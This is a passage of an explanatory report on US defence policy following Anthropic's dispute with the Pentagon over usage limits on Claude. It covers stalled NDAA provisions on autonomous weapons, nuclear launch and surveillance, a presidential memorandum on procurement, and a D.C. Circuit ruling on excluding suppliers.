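An early text from the House Armed Services Committee has sections on updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, reporting AI incidents, and deploying AI models rapidly. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a separate proposal to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

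| Subject | Main proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Make human judgment and weapons reviews a legal duty | In the Senate's draft NDAA; no sign that it has become law |
| Nuclear launch | Forbid AI from making the decision | Same |
| Domestic surveillance | Several Democratic bills; weaker wording in the draft NDAA | Same |
| Large AI contractors | Reporting requirements and voluntary guidance | Separate Senate bill from October; no sign that it has become law |
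| Blacklisting of suppliers | None that has drawn attention | Both supply-chain laws apparently unchanged |

The NDAA stalled over matters unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July in protest at the war with Iran. The House passed its own on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House leaders had arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the NDAA before sending it to the Senate, and Trump had said he would sign nothing else until the voter identification bill reached him. Congress usually passes an NDAA eventually, so some of the AI provisions may still survive. Even the rules Congress has already passed are slow to take effect. The 2026 act, which predates the public dispute, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess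 its major systems.

The executive branch moved faster, and in the Pentagon's favour. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum telling Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The change also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses.

Anthropic's refusal probably had some influence on the bills, since several appeared within about three months and covered the same two subjects. But members of both parties had proposed the nuclear ban in 2023, and Congress had been asking about Directive 3000.09 for years. The dispute seems to have given existing proposals more urgency, but it has not yet produced a law.

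### What other contractors fear

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling worries companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. CCIA, one of the four associations behind the April brief, focuses its commentary on the majority's reading of two verbs in the law. On that reading, "manipulate" can mean simply to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow, so neither requires bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

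Commercial software licences often limit how customers can use the product, so this reading could cover a great many suppliers. The Pentagon will not exclude them all, because it would have little software left to buy. Officials are more likely to use the threat of exclusion selectively, to win disputes over contract terms. The law still requires them to find that no milder measure is reasonably available before excluding a supplier, but a company would have to go to court to challenge that finding.

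The brief described the trouble one exclusion had already caused. Under federal contracting rules, an exclusion covers anything a contractor uses in performing the contract. Many of the associations' members had used Claude in products they sold to the government, or to help make those products. They spent weeks studying social media posts and changing official statements to work out whether they had to rebuild the products. The associations predicted that technology firms would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk.

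Trade associations have an interest in making such predictions, and the large companies have not left. On May 1, nine days after the associations filed their brief, eight agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. But these eight had accepted "lawful operational use" and so had little to fear from a dispute over limits. Firms that want to keep some limits, or that earn little from the government, are more likely to stay away, and the public may never hear about it.

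If the ruling stands, it will push suppliers to either accept every lawful use or not sell, as Thayer recommends. The full D.C. Circuit could still reverse it. Congress could also amend the law to require hostile intent, which Henderson believes it already does, but no such proposal seems to have made progress.
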